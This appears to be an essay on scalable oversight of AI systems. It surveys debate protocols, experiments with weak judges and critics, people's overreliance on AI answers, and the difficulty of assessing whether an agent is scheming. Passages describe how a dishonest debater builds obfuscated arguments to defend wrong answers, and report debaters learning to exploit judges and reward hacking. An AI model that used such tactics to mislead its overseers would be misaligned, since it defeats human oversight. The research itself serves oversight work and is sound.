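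A judge might see through this particular argument, since finding factors is plainly harder than proving that they exist. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics questions in their tests, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every one they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater chooses a claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument for a wrong answer will almost certainly contain false claims, but the debater doesn't need to know where they are.

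An honest expert may know from experience or a different method that a conclusion is wrong, but neither helps them find the bad step in an unfamiliar argument. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't reject an argument for those reasons alone.

Random checks work only on some arguments. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 2%. If the argument is robust enough to fail only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 20 checks will find at least one error in a failed argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for such checks to work, and they believe many important decisions lack such arguments. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification.

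### An opponent that gives probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to reduce this problem, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim. The prover earns a little more if the estimator finds its answer likely.
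2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover earns a reward if the new probabilities show that the earlier one was wrong in the direction it had stated.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and that verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

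The reward in each round is:

reward = weight × direction × (probability implied by the new answers − earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover called the earlier probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. Suppose the estimator gives a function a 90% chance of being correct, but its probabilities for the steps inside the function imply only 60%. A prover that had called the first figure too high earns −1 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.3 times the weight, and the estimator loses the same amount. The weight rises each round, so a truthful prover can recover any earlier losses once the estimator, or finally the person, gives a true answer.

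Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each one a 90% chance of being true while holding that one must be false, so the main claim fails even though every part looks likely. Whichever part the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little, even though nobody has found the flaw.

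Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a prover does best by answering almost all questions correctly, and that the estimator doesn't need vastly more computing power than the prover. They assume that an honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim in its own argument, and that the person judges the smallest claims correctly. The argument must also be stable, which means that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. If each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

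chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

An argument is stable when ρ is small. In an example adapted from the paper, 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. The conclusion that most studies support the drug fails only if at least 5 of those 20, or a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. If each step were wrong only 1% of the time, but never at the same time as another step, the conclusion would always fail.

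If a correct answer has no stable argument, the honest prover can lose and the method then rejects the answer. This is safer than accepting a wrong answer, but less useful than accepting the correct one. The method also needs far more computation when claims split into many parts. In the proof, the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

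The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. The proof concerns idealized players, so it doesn't show whether trained models would behave this way or how many real questions have stable arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition further.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

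Early experiments on debate gave encouraging results, but the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran a broader test in which weak language models judged stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate had no consistent advantage when the stronger system could choose which answer to defend. The weak judges did better with debate when the system was wrong, but worse when it was right.

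*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy of the same model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Programs and known solutions supplied the true verdicts. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro F1, compared with when the judge heard only the first model.

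| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own after reading the critic's opinion, and summarized it as if it were testimony. In the other three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Five pairings aren't enough to establish a rule, and the pairings that benefited also had the most capable models. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gained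 nothing, so we shouldn't assume that a critic can make up for a very weak judge.

Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which would make it a safer grader for training. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit with less computation.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each judge picked one of two statements before and after reading a debate. The AI judges in the table had no belief planted in their prompts.

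| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People improved with debate, but they were still right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although that group had started higher than the debate group. Combining several people's votes, with more weight on confident ones, worked better than relying on single judges and reached 65.3% accuracy.

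Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three small open models that Carro and colleagues tested. Gemma-3-4B is the most worrying case, because this weak judge was usually right before the debate but no better than chance after it. The AI judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the stronger ones had little room to improve.

AI judges on a panel sometimes gave up correct views when the majority disagreed. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who held a correct minority view abandoned it during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with an incorrect minority view corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, judges abandoned correct minority views 11.1% of the time and corrected incorrect ones 27.8% of the time. Models that share a background may be more easily persuaded by one another's mistakes, so adding more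 copies of the same overseer may not help.

These experiments measured debate as an aid to judging. Developers would also use it in training, where debaters can learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues report one experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training can lead to less reward hacking than ordinary training with an AI grader.

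### Overseers who expect the system to be right

Real overseers usually know what the system answered and expect it to be right, because capable systems usually are. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects people's judgment. In their larger study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing it was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

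Half of the participants also received a list of smaller questions to investigate. For example, if GPT-4 had chosen between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included a suggestion to look up the word each translation used for "cry". This splits the judgment into easier questions, much as in proposals for scalable oversight.

The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%, although that group is too small for a precise comparison. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions on the lists were likely to lead a nonexpert in a useful direction, so GPT-4 may have split the task badly. Splitting the answers into single facts and having a program check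 each one on the web didn't beat asking a model directly either.

Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the whole answer more whenever they confirmed any claim in it. A wrong answer usually contains many true claims, so an overseer who checks them one by one can find a lot of misleading support for it. To prevent this, the overseer needs to know which claims the conclusion depends on.

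In a separate study, 192 people discussed similar questions with an older model, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments raised accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but not overall. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with AI judges. A method that catches more of a system's rare errors could be useful even when it doesn't raise average accuracy.

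In an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people were less accurate after longer conversations with the model. The participants may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. The advantage of this strategy disappears as models come to know everything their overseers know.

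### Smaller jobs for weak overseers

Some researchers have tried giving weak overseers tasks that don't require a verdict on the whole answer, such as commenting on it, which may be easier than grading it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the strong model solved 71.7% alone and 75.0% after criticism from a model that solved only 40.0% itself. The gain was just two problems. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the share of correct responses rose more clearly, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

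Part of the gain probably comes from getting a second attempt, since the strong model was never tested revising an answer without a critique. With 16 attempts at each IFEval request, it produced at least one correct response to 77.8% of requests without revision and to 90.8% with the weak model's critiques. When the researchers deliberately reused a harmful critique wherever they could find one, the figure was still 88.0%. They also train the strong model on useful critiques, which they identify partly by checking whether the revised answer is correct, so someone still needs to know the correct answers.

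Specialists might be able to rule out a wrong answer even when none of them knows the right one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a system's accuracy this way on multiple-choice questions. For each question, one randomly chosen specialist says whether the answer lies in their field. A cardiologist might say that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease. A system that chose heart disease is then wrong, while one that chose something else may be right or wrong. For questions with K options where a specialist has ruled one out:

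accuracy = (K − 1) × (share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option) − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%. According to Yin and colleagues' formula, matching the precision of an ordinary answer key takes about 3.4 times as many labels in this example. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71 times as many.

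On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. But the researchers simulated the specialists' replies from the known answers, so the replies contained no mistakes. Mistakes by real specialists would have a large effect because the formula multiplies them. If 2% of the rejections in the four-option example ruled out the correct answer, the estimate would drop from 85% to about 80%. The method also estimates only average accuracy, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

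A second model can also flag likely errors without giving a verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) has one model answer a question, then measures how improbable each word of the answer is according to a second model. If the first model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second should assign that year a low probability, because the correct year is 1941.

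On MMLU, the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer from the first model than to a right one 73% of the time, on average across pairs of models. The first model's uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. Disagreement between the models therefore caught some errors that the first model made confidently. But on trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty often identified errors better than disagreement did.

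The gap in ability between the two models had little effect on the MMLU results, which suggests that a peer with different training can be a useful check. But in the results that Gorbett and Jana highlight, the second model was always more accurate than the first, so those results are weak evidence that a less capable model can check a stronger one. This method also misses any mistake that both models make.

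### When the parts still need judgment

Most of these tests used questions with a definite answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a judgment that has no answer key. It examines a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

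They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research tries to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely give a powerful agent the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence. One part of the assessment might be to judge how much an experiment on a different model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about the new agent. This is a smaller question than whether the new agent is safe, but experts could still disagree about it, and a mistake could invalidate the conclusion.

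Training can make such mistakes harder to find, because if people reward research that looks correct to them, the remaining errors will be the ones people tend to miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose many earlier mistakes, but here developers might trust the assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting still helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, even when the parts require judgment. They regard how often this holds in alignment research as an open question. The payroll example is favorable because the dispute ended with a version number. A dispute about an experiment's relevance might end with two smaller disagreements about relevance, leaving the overseer nothing to look up.

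Combining the parts is a separate difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has produced ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would be very reassuring, but these might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before any research there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, and that a single sound paper would rule it out. But each paper has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, which would make it worthless.

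| What the ten papers rest on | Chance that all ten are worthless | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated assumptions | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 50 billion |
| One shared assumption | 10% | 2% |

An overseer who treated the papers as independent would understate the risk by a factor of a billion. Reviewing each paper more carefully wouldn't fix this if the reviewers accepted the theory too. A weak grader and a strong one could correctly agree that each paper's reasoning follows from its assumptions. The error would come from combining the verdicts on the papers as if they were independent. Correlated errors similarly limit how much averaging many checklist items can help.

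Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are hidden in the training data of the agents that wrote the papers or in the habits of the people who review them. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing versions of amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate don't have a good way to handle such dependencies. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator specify how claims depend on one another, but the estimator would still have to identify those dependencies.

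Relying on fewer papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but overseers would have to trust whoever selects the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new papers that capture the findings of a large collection. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then review the short set, and the second agent's score would indicate how much of the collection it preserves. If the originals share a false assumption, though, an accurate summary will repeat it.

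### Who could write the key?

Exam grading avoids most of these difficulties because examiners who know the subject write the official answers before the grading starts. The weak graders in Lin's experiment depended on those answers.

When a task is beyond the overseers, it isn't clear who could list what a correct answer should contain. Experts can't do this if none of them knows the answer. A stronger AI system might be able to, but the overseers would then have to decide whether to trust its list, which is the same kind of problem they started with. If the list comes from a copy of the system under review, it may contain the same mistake as the answer.

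Sometimes nobody has to write the answer key in advance. A program can test code, and an experiment can show whether a prediction was right. Debate can lead to a small question that already has a settled answer, as when the programmer looks up a version number. Specialists may each know part of the key, so together they can reject an answer even if none of them could supply a better one. These options work only where a judgment involves something that people or instruments can check. For the ten papers, that would mean finding a test of the theory they share.

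Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on problems with known answers that the overseers don't have. Nonexperts could judge work that experts have already graded, or agents could work on research questions that scientists settled after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them. Such tests would show which methods fail even under favorable conditions. But a method that passed would have worked only on questions that people could eventually settle, and a much more capable system may raise questions that they can't.
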